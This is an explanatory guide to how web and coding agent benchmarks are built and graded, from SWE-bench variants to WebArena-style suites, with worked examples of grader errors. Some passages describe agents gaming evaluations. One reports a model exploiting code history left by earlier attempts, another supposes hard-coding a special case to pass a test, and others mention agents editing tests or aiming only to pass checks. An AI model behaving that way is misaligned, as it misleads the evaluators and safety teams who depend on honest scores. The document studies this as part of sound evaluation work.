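# Evaluating web-browsing and software-engineering agents: tasks, success criteria and common pitfalls

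## What is being measured when an agent browses the web or edits code?

A web-browsing agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. A software-engineering agent works in a repository, the folder that holds a program's source code and its history, where it reads files, changes code and runs commands. Developers, researchers and government institutes test both kinds on benchmarks, which are fixed suites of tasks with a check at the end of each task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can solve complex problems by using tools over many turns, with feedback along the way. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage.

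An agent's benchmark score is the percentage of tasks on which a model, running in particular control software and under particular limits, produced a result that passed a check. Changing the tasks, the software, the limits or the check can change the score even if the model stays the same.

For example, a user might ask a web agent to find the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and order one to their home address. A software agent might receive this bug report: "When I export exactly 100 rows, the file contains only 99."

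### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

An attempt is one try by one agent at one task. It begins when the evaluation harness sets up a fresh environment. The harness is the software that starts the agent on each task, limits its resources and collects the results. For the kettle task, the environment might be a copy of an online shop with a logged-in customer and an empty basket. For the export bug, it is a container (an isolated software installation) with the repository as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The harness then gives the agent the instruction.

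An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which connects the model to the environment. The model on its own takes in text or images and outputs text. The scaffold turns that output into clicks and commands, feeds the results back, supplies the model's prompts and tools, trims the history when it grows too long, and determines when to stop.

In the shop, the first observation is the start page, which the scaffold passes on as a screenshot, the page's underlying text structure, or both. The model replies with an action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box. The shop returns a list of products, which becomes the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent has compared prices, checked the capacity, filled the basket and confirmed the order. In the repository, the observations are mostly text. The agent searches for the export function, opens the file, perhaps writes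 a short script that exports 100 rows to reproduce the fault, changes one comparison in a loop, and runs the existing tests to check whether the change broke something else.

The attempt ends when the model declares the task finished or uses up its budget. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) lists the maximum number of steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and minutes as stopping rules that a paper should disclose. Money and computing resources such as memory can also run out. The attempt leaves behind a trajectory, which is the full record of its observations, outputs and actions, along with whatever the agent changed in the environment.

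The grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the kettle, a script might check the shop's database for a new order with the right product, quantity and address. For the bug, the harness runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these failed before the repair and should now pass, and the rest should still pass. SWE-bench, the best-known family of such tasks, works this way. A grader can also be a person or a language model (a "model judge"). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the three kinds of grader. Scripts and tests are fast, cheap and reproducible but tend to reject valid variations. Model judges handle open-ended work better, but their judgments vary from one call to the next and need to be calibrated against those of people. Human graders are slow and expensive.

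Many developers use "harness" for both the scaffold and the evaluation harness, and an attempt may also be called a "trial" or a "rollout". The two uses of "harness" cause the most confusion, because the scaffold is part of what is being tested and the evaluation harness is part of the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) separate the two in their code for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their evaluation harness requires a scaffold to provide only one function, which takes a task and returns a response. This let them run different scaffolds on the same benchmark. On a web benchmark they ran SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser Use, which drives the browser through an automation library. On a coding benchmark they ran SWE-Agent, which has its own interface for editing repositories, and a general-purpose scaffold.

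A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, because scaffolds differ in what they show the model and what they let it do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two reports that put nominally the same model about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark. The reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which figure to cite.

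### Why an outcome is harder to grade than an answer

A test of written answers needs a prompt, a response and a rule for judging the response. But an agent's attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and the result may be a changed database or program. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network for AI measurement, excludes agent evaluations partly because they raise additional questions about reliability, scaffold design and how the isolated environment is configured.

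Most tasks allow many valid paths. The web agent can reach the right kettle through the search box, a category page or a price filter. The software agent can repair the loop or replace it with a library call without the fault. Anthropic advises against checking whether an agent followed specific steps in a specific order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Evaluations usually avoid this problem by grading the result instead of the path, but that fails when the instruction restricts the path. If the user asked for a kettle from one particular seller, choosing the same kettle from another seller is a mistake.

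It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has succeeded when it takes an unforeseen approach. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, attempted a flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. An airline might disagree, and the result depended on whose wishes the grader was written to count.

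The environment also changes as the agent works. Dong and colleagues note that the same click on a website can have different effects depending on who is logged in, what happened earlier in the session and what other services have changed in the meantime. A repository in a container is more self-contained, but an early wrong edit can still distort the results of every later test the agent runs. State can also leak from one attempt into the next. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the code history left by earlier attempts, so each attempt should start from a clean environment.

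The grader has to infer the outcome from evidence. An agent's closing message that it has placed an order is weak evidence, and a confirmation page is better. For tasks that modify data, WebArena, a widely used suite of browser tasks, also checks the records behind the site. Evidence about code changes is also incomplete, because tests run a program on only a handful of inputs. If a program fails on large tables, an agent could add a special case for exactly 100 rows, which would pass a test with 100 rows but leave the bug in place for 200.

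### How the score relates to true success

The usual score is the share of tasks on which the agent's attempt is graded as a pass. Evaluators want to know the true success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the instruction asked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that the aim is for failures to reflect genuine limits of the model and for passes to reflect complete and valid solutions. If every attempt meets that aim, the score equals the true success rate.

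A grader can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct attempt marked as failed, and a false positive is an incorrect attempt marked as passed. The table illustrates both with invented numbers for 100 attempts.

| | Work is correct | Work is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | 50 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) |
| **Grader fails it** | 10 (false negatives) | 32 (genuine failures) |

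The top row gives the score, 58%, and the left column gives the true success rate, 60%. The grader got 18 verdicts wrong, but the score is off by only two points because the two kinds of error shift it in opposite directions and nearly cancel. A score can therefore be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

That luck does not carry over to other agents. Let t be the true success rate, b the share of correct attempts that the grader fails, and a the share of incorrect attempts that it passes. Then

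score = t × (1 − b) + (1 − t) × a.

In the table, the false negative rate b is 10 out of 60, or about 17%, and the false positive rate a is 8 out of 40, or 20%. With the same grader, an agent that truly succeeds on 90% of tasks would score 77%, and one that succeeds on 20% would score about 33%. The weak agent's score is too high because many of its attempts are incorrect and some of those pass by mistake, while the strong agent's score is too low, so a real gap of 70 points shrinks to 44. The rates a and b also differ between agents. An agent that favours unusual but valid solutions will have more false negatives, and one that aims only to pass the check will have more false positives, so two equally capable agents can get different scores.

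A broken task is one whose instructions, environment or grader prevent a fair verdict. For example, a task might ask the agent to buy a 1.5-litre kettle from a shop that doesn't stock one. In an example Anthropic gives from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. A broken task can spoil every attempt at it, whereas a false negative is an error in a single verdict. If five tasks in a hundred are impossible, a perfect agent scores 95%. When a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than hard. This heuristic can't catch tasks whose checks are so loose that almost anything passes.

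Researchers define "broken" tasks differently. Dong and colleagues use the word only for tasks with infeasible instructions, outdated reference answers, or an environment or harness that blocks completion. They count a correct result that the checker rejects as a false negative. OpenAI also calls a coding task broken when its tests are too strict or too lax, so the two sources' counts of broken tasks measure different things.

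### What depends on the numbers

Scores of this kind help to sell models. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) used benchmark results to present the model as state of the art in browsing, computer use and software engineering. According to NIST's call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, robust evaluation practices inform procurement decisions. Developers also base safety decisions partly on evaluations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, evaluations indicate when a model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*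 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations that showed advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it placed the model at that level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, from November 2026, still groups evaluations by the High and Critical levels.

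Grading errors affect these readers differently. False positives are the bigger problem for a buyer because they make an agent look more useful than it is, while a safety team should worry more about false negatives, which can hide an ability that should have triggered safeguards.

### Four stages at which a score can go wrong

Dong and colleagues treat a score as the output of a pipeline with four stages: task construction, trajectory observation, scoring and reporting. They designed this pipeline for agents that operate graphical interfaces, including websites, but each stage has a counterpart in the evaluation of coding agents.

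Task construction means setting the instruction, the environment and the standard for success. A live shopping site can change after the task is written, and a bug report can omit a requirement that the tests enforce. Tasks can also be contaminated, meaning that the model has been exposed to them or their solutions. If the fix for a bug was in the model's training data, or the agent can look it up during the attempt, a pass may show little more than access to the answer.

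Observation concerns what evidence the trajectory preserves. If the log records clicks but no screenshots, a grader may not be able to tell which kettle was on the page when the agent pressed "buy". Without a record of commands, a grader cannot tell from a finished code change whether the agent diagnosed the fault or copied the repair. At the scoring stage, the grader turns this evidence into a verdict, and false negatives and false positives arise. Dong and colleagues say a sound checker should test exactly what the task statement declares.

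When the verdicts are published only as a percentage, readers cannot tell whether a failure came from a bad plan, a misplaced click, an outdated page or a faulty check. Without details of the scaffold and budget, they also cannot reconstruct how the result was produced. The causes of failure need different repairs. A stronger model cannot find a product that the shop has withdrawn, and an agent that cannot read a kettle's capacity will still fail after the checker is improved. Dong and colleagues warn that developers who count every failed verdict against the agent rank systems wrongly and work on the wrong component.

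## How is a software-engineering task built, and what counts as solving it?

Most coding benchmarks reuse work that programmers have already done. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to turn a finished repair back into an open problem, and the designers of most later suites either copied the method or tried to fix its weaknesses.

### From a merged change to a task

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs and ask for features by opening an "issue". A programmer who wants to resolve the issue submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Careful programmers include tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. When a pull request resolves an issue and includes tests, a benchmark designer has a description of a problem,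 a working solution and a way to check other solutions.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the roughly 11,400 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they restored the repository to its state just before the change. The pull request's changes to test files became the hidden tests, and its other changes became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The agent's instruction is the text of the issue, plus any comments posted before the programmer's first version of the fix, since later comments might reveal the solution.

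Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice, once on the old code and once with the gold patch applied. A **fail-to-pass** test fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch, so it checks whether the problem is fixed. A **pass-to-pass** test passes both times, so it checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. They dropped every candidate task that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduces, because an agent cannot be expected to guess the name the original programmer chose. This left 2,294 tasks.

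The rule about new names affects what such a benchmark can cover. New features often need new functions, and tests that call them cannot start on the old code. According to *SWE-Bench++* (2025), automatic pipelines have to discard these cases as errors, which severely limits how many feature requests they can include.

To grade an attempt, the harness restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent solves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test that produces no result counts as failed, and a patch that the harness cannot apply scores zero. The harness never compares the agent's patch with the gold patch, so a very different repair can pass.

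The median task has a description of 140 words and a gold patch that changes about 15 lines in a single function. It has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often determines whether the bug counts as fixed. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues gave it a selection of files and asked it to write the patch directly, rather than having it work as an agent.

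### One task worked through

The task django-11451 comes from Django, a framework for building websites that supplied 850 of the 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the gold patch and the issue's title, "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". `authenticate()` checks someone's username and password when they log in. Without a username there is no account to look for, so the query is wasted.

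The agent receives the issue and the unrepaired repository. When it opens the right file, it finds a function that works roughly like this:

1. If the caller gave no username, look for one under the site's own login field, which might be an email address.
2. Ask the database for the matching account.
3. If there is one, check the password.

The gold patch adds two lines between steps 1 and 2, `if username is None or password is None:` and `return`. If either value is missing, the function now ends before it reaches the database.

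A fail-to-pass test for this issue would call `authenticate()` without a username and check that it makes no database queries. The old code makes one query, so it fails the test, and the code with the gold patch passes. The pass-to-pass tests come from the same test files and cover behaviour that already worked, such as ordinary logins. Django tasks average about 86 pass-to-pass tests and about nine fail-to-pass tests.

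An agent could also solve the task by wrapping steps 2 and 3 in a condition, so that they run only when both values are present. The code would look different from the gold patch but behave the same way, and it would pass.

Suppose instead that the agent adds the correct two lines but puts them before step 1. A call with no username still makes no query, so the fail-to-pass test passes. But if a site's code passes an email address instead of a username, the function now returns before it looks for the address, and every such login fails. The harness would accept this patch unless a pass-to-pass test logged in a user by email.

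A patch that checks only for a missing username is harder to judge. It makes the change requested in the title, but the gold patch also handles a missing password. If a hidden test checks for that too, the narrower patch fails.

### What SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro changed

The filters in SWE-bench ensure that the gold patch passes the tests, but other correct patches may still fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported in an issue that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test requires the repaired function to show a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers settled on while discussing the pull request. The issue mentions neither the wording nor the need for a warning, so an agent would have to guess both.

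OpenAI and the SWE-bench team asked 93 Python developers to look for such problems in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the description was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. Together with other faults, this removed 68.3% of the tasks. Of the roughly 540 remaining, 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

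GPT-4o's best score, then a leading model's, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of the rise, since fewer than 10% of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were unfair, not just hard.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of the original SWE-bench tasks, with the same instructions and tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs. A later audit by OpenAI found faulty tests that the reviewers had missed.

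Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, wanted longer and more varied tasks. They counted 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need a change of only one or two lines. For their own benchmark they left out trivial edits, and the average gold patch has 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench. They also capped the number of tasks from any one repository at 100, whereas Django alone accounts for 37% of SWE-bench. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and fall into three sets:

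| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Tasks and results are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Tasks are private, as a later check for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 owned by start-ups | Tasks are private, results are public |

Deng and colleagues took the tasks from successive versions of each codebase, but the messages accompanying those versions often have too little detail to serve as instructions. People therefore rewrote the available material as an issue-style problem statement and added a list of requirements based on what the hidden tests check. For example, if a test looks for a particular error message, the requirements include that message. When a task calls for new functions or classes, the agent also receives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. The added detail allows the benchmark to include feature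 requests that the original method had to drop, but it makes the instructions much longer.

### Tasks with no original fix

Other designers write the tasks themselves. The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, which are based on 91 active repositories. There are 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Go and Python, and five each in JavaScript and Rust, according to *MemTrace* (2026), a paper about memory for coding agents that uses the full set in its experiments. Nobody has merged the solutions into the real projects, as Epoch AI notes, so there is no public fix for a model to have learned.

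Since there is no merged fix, there are no tests to inherit. Task authors write a grader for each task by hand, based on the behaviour that the instruction describes. According to the documentation for Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the grader accepts any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever names or structure the agent chose. Reviewers use a reference solution to check the task, but it plays no part in grading. The verdict is still all-or-nothing, although the grader also records the fraction of tests passed.

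*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) went further and dropped all-or-nothing grading. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks for codebases they knew well. The requests are about as long as those in the original SWE-bench, with a median of 148 words, but the changes are some thirty times as large, with a median of 471 lines in the reference solution. The engineers had to follow rules about what may make a task hard. A task may depend on an unwritten convention that the agent can discover by reading the code, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository. If a task accepts only one implementation, the request must signal this.

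Each task has a list of criteria, usually about ten, with weights that add up to 1. Almost all of the criteria are automatic tests, and a model judge decides less than 1% of the total weight. Some criteria are "blockers", which the change must meet to score above a cap. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", conditions that carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the agent violates them. With weights wᵢ, results cᵢ between 0 and 1, and a cap κ, the score for one attempt is:

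- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and κ, if the gates hold but a blocker fails;
- Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

An agent that meets criteria worth 0.85 normally scores 0.85, but if one of the criteria it missed is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, it scores 0.60. If the task has a gate against editing the project's own tests and the agent edited them, it scores zero. Blockers lowered the score in 7.8% of 3,495 attempts by seven models, and gates set it to zero in 2.3%.

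Partial credit helps tell weaker models apart. Four of the seven models earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, so an all-or-nothing score would have given them nearly the same score. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%.

But the percentage is no longer the share of tasks solved. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, yet it earned full marks in only 26.6% of its attempts. A maintainer may have no use for a change that meets two-thirds of the criteria. The weights also depend on the author's judgment. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, so low scores are partly due to that selection.

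### Grading a container or a whole program

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at the command line to compile code, train a model or configure a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as having 89 handwritten tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check the container's final state rather than a patch. For a task that involves setting up a web server, for example, a test might request a page and check the reply.

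Terminal-Bench's tasks fall into 16 categories, including software engineering, security, scientific computing and games (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lists several of them), so a Terminal-Bench score is a broader measure than a code-repair score. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' everyday work, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine jobs. This competing benchmark draws its own tasks from real use.

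*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

To produce the tests, Yang and colleagues had another agent run the original program with many inputs and record its output and the files it created. This agent could read the source code. It tracked which lines the tests had reached and wrote more tests for the rest. Yang and colleagues then discarded tests that the original program did not pass reliably and tests that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

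A task counts as solved only if every test passes, which is a severe standard with so many tests. A rebuilt program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass all of them less than half the time. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, none solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The researchers also report the share of tests passed, but only to compare models, since one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw.

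ProgramBench has the unusual advantage that its instructions can hardly be too vague, because an agent that is unsure what the program should do can run the original to find out.

### Short requests, long specifications and fixed tests

In ordinary software work, there is rarely a finished program to consult, and requests are brief. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems were that sparse.

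Kim and colleagues then produced shorter versions of 381 benchmark tasks, keeping the repository and gold patch the same. The success rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Neither an informal style nor leaving out the steps to reproduce a bug made a consistent difference, but leaving out the desired behaviour reduced the success rate on bug fixes by 8 points. The seven models did not include the strongest ones available, which might be better at inferring the missing details.

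The website of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of larger engineering tasks, shows how much the two kinds of instruction can differ. It displays a SWE-bench Pro task in which Open Library, an online book catalogue, needs to start using data from Google Books. The instruction is 6,008 characters long and contains about 39 code symbols, such as the names of functions and files. It specifies which function must fetch the data, which file to put it in, and when the server should use Google Books. The example of a realistic request beside it is a team chat message of 639 characters with no code symbols.

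An agent that receives the long version still has to write the code, but someone else has already made many of the design decisions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their evaluation as a test of whether a model can implement a change after receiving significant detail, not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

The detail is there because of the tests. Anyone who writes a test in advance generally needs to know the exact interface it will use, as Henry Ehrenberg, the lead researcher on Senior SWE-Bench, explains in a talk published with Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026). One of his examples is a feature for Harbor, a program for running agent evaluations, that lets a single task have several steps. The original code recognises such a task by a folder called `steps`. The programmer could just as well have called it `phases`, but a test that creates a folder called `steps`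 would reject that solution. The benchmark designer can put the name in the instruction, which takes a decision away from the agent, or leave it out and fail valid solutions that use another name.

When Deng and colleagues removed the extra detail from SWE-bench Pro and gave agents only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false negatives, because agents with more freedom write solutions that the tests do not expect. This probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build, so some of the additional failures may be genuine. The experiment cannot separate the two kinds of failure, and the same uncertainty applies to the smaller drop that Kim and colleagues found.

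Tests of outward behaviour, as in DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE, avoid part of the problem because the agent can name its internal functions as it likes. They work best when they can use an existing interface. If the task is to add a new command, the test still has to call that command by name.

Senior SWE-Bench deals with this by writing some of its tests after the attempt. An expert prepares a general recipe for what to check, such as whether several steps run in the right order. After the agent submits its patch, a second agent reads the code, finds the name of the folder or command, and writes tests to match. A model judge reviews these tests, which then run like any others. To check the process, Snorkel AI runs it repeatedly on the reference solution, which should always pass, and on an empty one, which should always fail. The method makes grading slower and more expensive, and the tests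 can differ from one attempt to the next.

Short requests also leave open which unstated requirements a grader can fairly test. Snorkel AI allows tests of established practices in the codebase that affect how the software works, such as using the existing login system for a new feature. It also allows tests of general good practice where there is no reasonable alternative, such as limiting how many items a service sends at once when it could return 20 million.

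As of July 2026, there were about 50 of the benchmark's 100 tasks on which no agent had met the full standard, which includes code quality. When Snorkel AI gave agents more guidance, they solved all but about five. Most of the tasks are therefore possible, and much of the difficulty comes from what the short request leaves out. The grader might still reject some reasonable ways of filling those gaps.

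## How is a web task built, and what counts as completing it?

Websites are harder to preserve than code repositories, which a benchmark designer can store exactly as they were on a certain day. Websites run on other people's servers and their content keeps changing, so some designers build copies that they control, while others send the agent to the real web. This choice affects how they can check the result, because only someone who runs a site can look in its database.

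### Copied sites

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a self-hosted suite that several later suites extend or correct. Its designers reviewed about 200 examples from their browsing histories, grouped the sites by type, and set up one site for each of the four most prominent types: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site where programmers share code, and the back office of an online shop. They added a map, a copy of the English Wikipedia and a few simple tools. The sites run on open-source software with data from real sites, and a script can reset their containers to the original state.

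The 812 tasks come from 241 instruction templates with blanks to fill in. In some tasks the agent has to find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others it has to reach a certain page or change something, for example by writing a forum post. Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of 170 tasks. About half of their failures came from misreading the instruction, giving only part of the answer or leaving the job unfinished.

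VisualWebArena followed with 910 tasks on three sites, for which an agent has to understand images as well as text. In both suites, an agent's changes during one task carry over to the next, as Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro*. Their own suite starts fresh containers before every task. It has 300 tasks, each written separately instead of from a shared template, on 20 sites that imitate services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. The designers adapted nine of the sites from open-source programs and built the other 11 with AI help. Of the 300 tasks, 96 involve more than one site and 79 depend on audio or video. To exclude easy tasks, Kerboua and colleagues discarded any that a test agent solved on its first attempt.

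*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) uses office software instead. Its 33 tasks cover jobs such as filtering a list, filling in a form or ordering a laptop on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT and staff requests. Filling the task templates with different values produces 19,912 variants. The agent works on real ServiceNow installations in the cloud, so WorkArena falls between the two families. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), nobody can return such an installation to an exact earlier state. Each WorkArena task comes with a script that completes it, which serves the same purpose as a gold patch. The script proves that the task is possible, and if it stops working after a platform update, the designers know the task needs repair.

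### Live sites

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking and BBC News. GPT-4 produced most of the tasks from examples, and people checked them. The benchmark excludes sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors.

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on these tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that the tasks were too easy. They wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100. They built their own suite, Online-Mind2Web, partly from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks that crowdworkers had written for real sites. Of the 650 Mind2Web tasks they sampled, 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. The final suite, which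 also includes new tasks, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and the Google agent solves only 22% of a sample. They grade difficulty by how many steps a person needed: up to five is easy, six to ten is medium, and more than ten is hard.

*AssistantBench* does not tell the agent which site to use. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) asked people for questions that had recently taken them several minutes of browsing, and had others write variations. The benchmark contains 214 questions, with answers spread over 258 sites. One is to find the highest-rated Daniel Craig film that is under 150 minutes and available on Netflix in the United States. The designers kept only questions with a short answer that was unlikely to change soon, and added a date where that helped, but the answer to the film question could still change with Netflix's catalogue.

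| Suite | Tasks | Sites | Where the agent works | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 6 | Containers | Answer, page address, page content or database |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 3 | Containers | The same, plus images |
| WorkArena | 19,912 variants of 33 tasks | 1 platform | ServiceNow's cloud | Database, page or answer |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | 20 | Containers, fresh for each task | List of criteria |
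| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 | Live web | Person or model judge |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 | Live web | Person or model judge |
| AssistantBench | 214 | 258 | Live web | Reference answer |

### Ways to check the result

The simplest check compares the agent's final message with a stored answer. WebArena does this in three ways. If the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the reply must be exactly "Samantha Jones". If the task is to find a customer's name and email address, both must appear somewhere in the reply. If the task is to compare walking and driving times, a language model checks whether the reply means the same as the reference, so "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" both count.

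When a task should end on a particular page, a script can check the address in the browser. For example, an agent asked to open the code changes assigned to its user passes if the browser is at the address of the GitLab list filtered for that user. A script can also check the text on a page. One WebArena task is to ask in a forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The script finds the latest post, checks its address to confirm that it is in the New York forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text, so a post that asked "Is a car necessary in NYC?" would fail.

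For tasks that change something, a script can check the result by querying the site's database, as in the kettle example. WorkArena's grader checks orders this way, so an agent that fills in the form without submitting it fails. But the query covers only the records the designer thought to check. An agent that placed the right order and also cancelled an old one might still pass.

On the open web, designers have no database to query, so AssistantBench compares the agent's answer with a reference and gives partial credit. For text, the score depends on how many words the two have in common. For a number, it is

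score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger ÷ smaller)),

where "larger" and "smaller" are the agent's number and the reference in order of size. If a nursery charges $1,000 and the agent answers $2,000, the score is 1 − log₁₀ 2, or about 0.70. An answer that is ten times too high or too low scores zero. If a question has several parts, such as the names and fees of several nurseries, the agent returns labelled pairs and the grader scores each one. A parent would hardly call a fee that is off by a factor of two 70% correct, but Yoran and colleagues also report the share of exact matches.

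Many tasks on live websites have no fixed answer. In WebVoyager, only 22.3% of the tasks have a reference answer that the designers considered complete and stable for a while. The rest are open-ended, have too many correct answers to list, or depend on current information such as the price of a flight. WebVoyager uses human judgment as its main measure, but it also gives a model judge the task, the agent's reply and the last few screenshots. In one example, the agent has to find the shop nearest to a Los Angeles postcode where a customer can collect an iPad cover, and the judge can compare the shop in the reply with the one in the screenshots. The last screenshots may not show a decisive earlier step, such as setting a price filter, so the judge for Online-Mind2Web first picks out the important screenshots from the whole attempt.

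WebArena-Pro combines several of these checks. Each task has a short list of criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. In one task, the agent has to read a chat about a project and record a change in a new file. It must open the chat history and type the right file name, and the file must exist and state that the client meeting has moved to next Thursday. The first two criteria concern actions, which Anthropic advises against checking. An agent that prepared the file elsewhere and uploaded it would fail the second criterion because it never typed the name into the site.

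Kerboua and colleagues try to compensate for this through their grading. If a criterion has one unmistakable result, they use only a script to check it. Otherwise, they run a script first, then search for patterns in the agent's actions and page addresses, and finally use a model judge. A pass at any stage is final, so the later stages can catch unusual but correct solutions that the earlier ones missed, but can't correct a mistaken pass.

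### One task worked through

In one WebArena task, the agent must find which of the top ten posts in a book forum recommend a single book. Dong and colleagues found an attempt in which the agent listed all five correct recommendations, but the grader still recorded a failure.

A simplified version with invented data shows how this can happen. Suppose that three of the ten posts recommend a single book. The reference answer is the list *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Dune* and *The Left Hand of Darkness*, and the check is that each title appears in the reply:

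- `must_include(reply, "Nineteen Eighty-Four")`
- `must_include(reply, "Dune")`
- `must_include(reply, "The Left Hand of Darkness")`

The agent has to open the forum, sort the posts, read all ten, ignore those that recommend several books or none, and report the titles. Three agents might reply as follows:

| Reply | Is it correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nineteen Eighty-Four, Dune, The Left Hand of Darkness | Yes | Pass |
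| 1984, Dune, The Left Hand of Darkness | Yes | Fail |
| Every book that any of the ten posts mentions | No | Pass |

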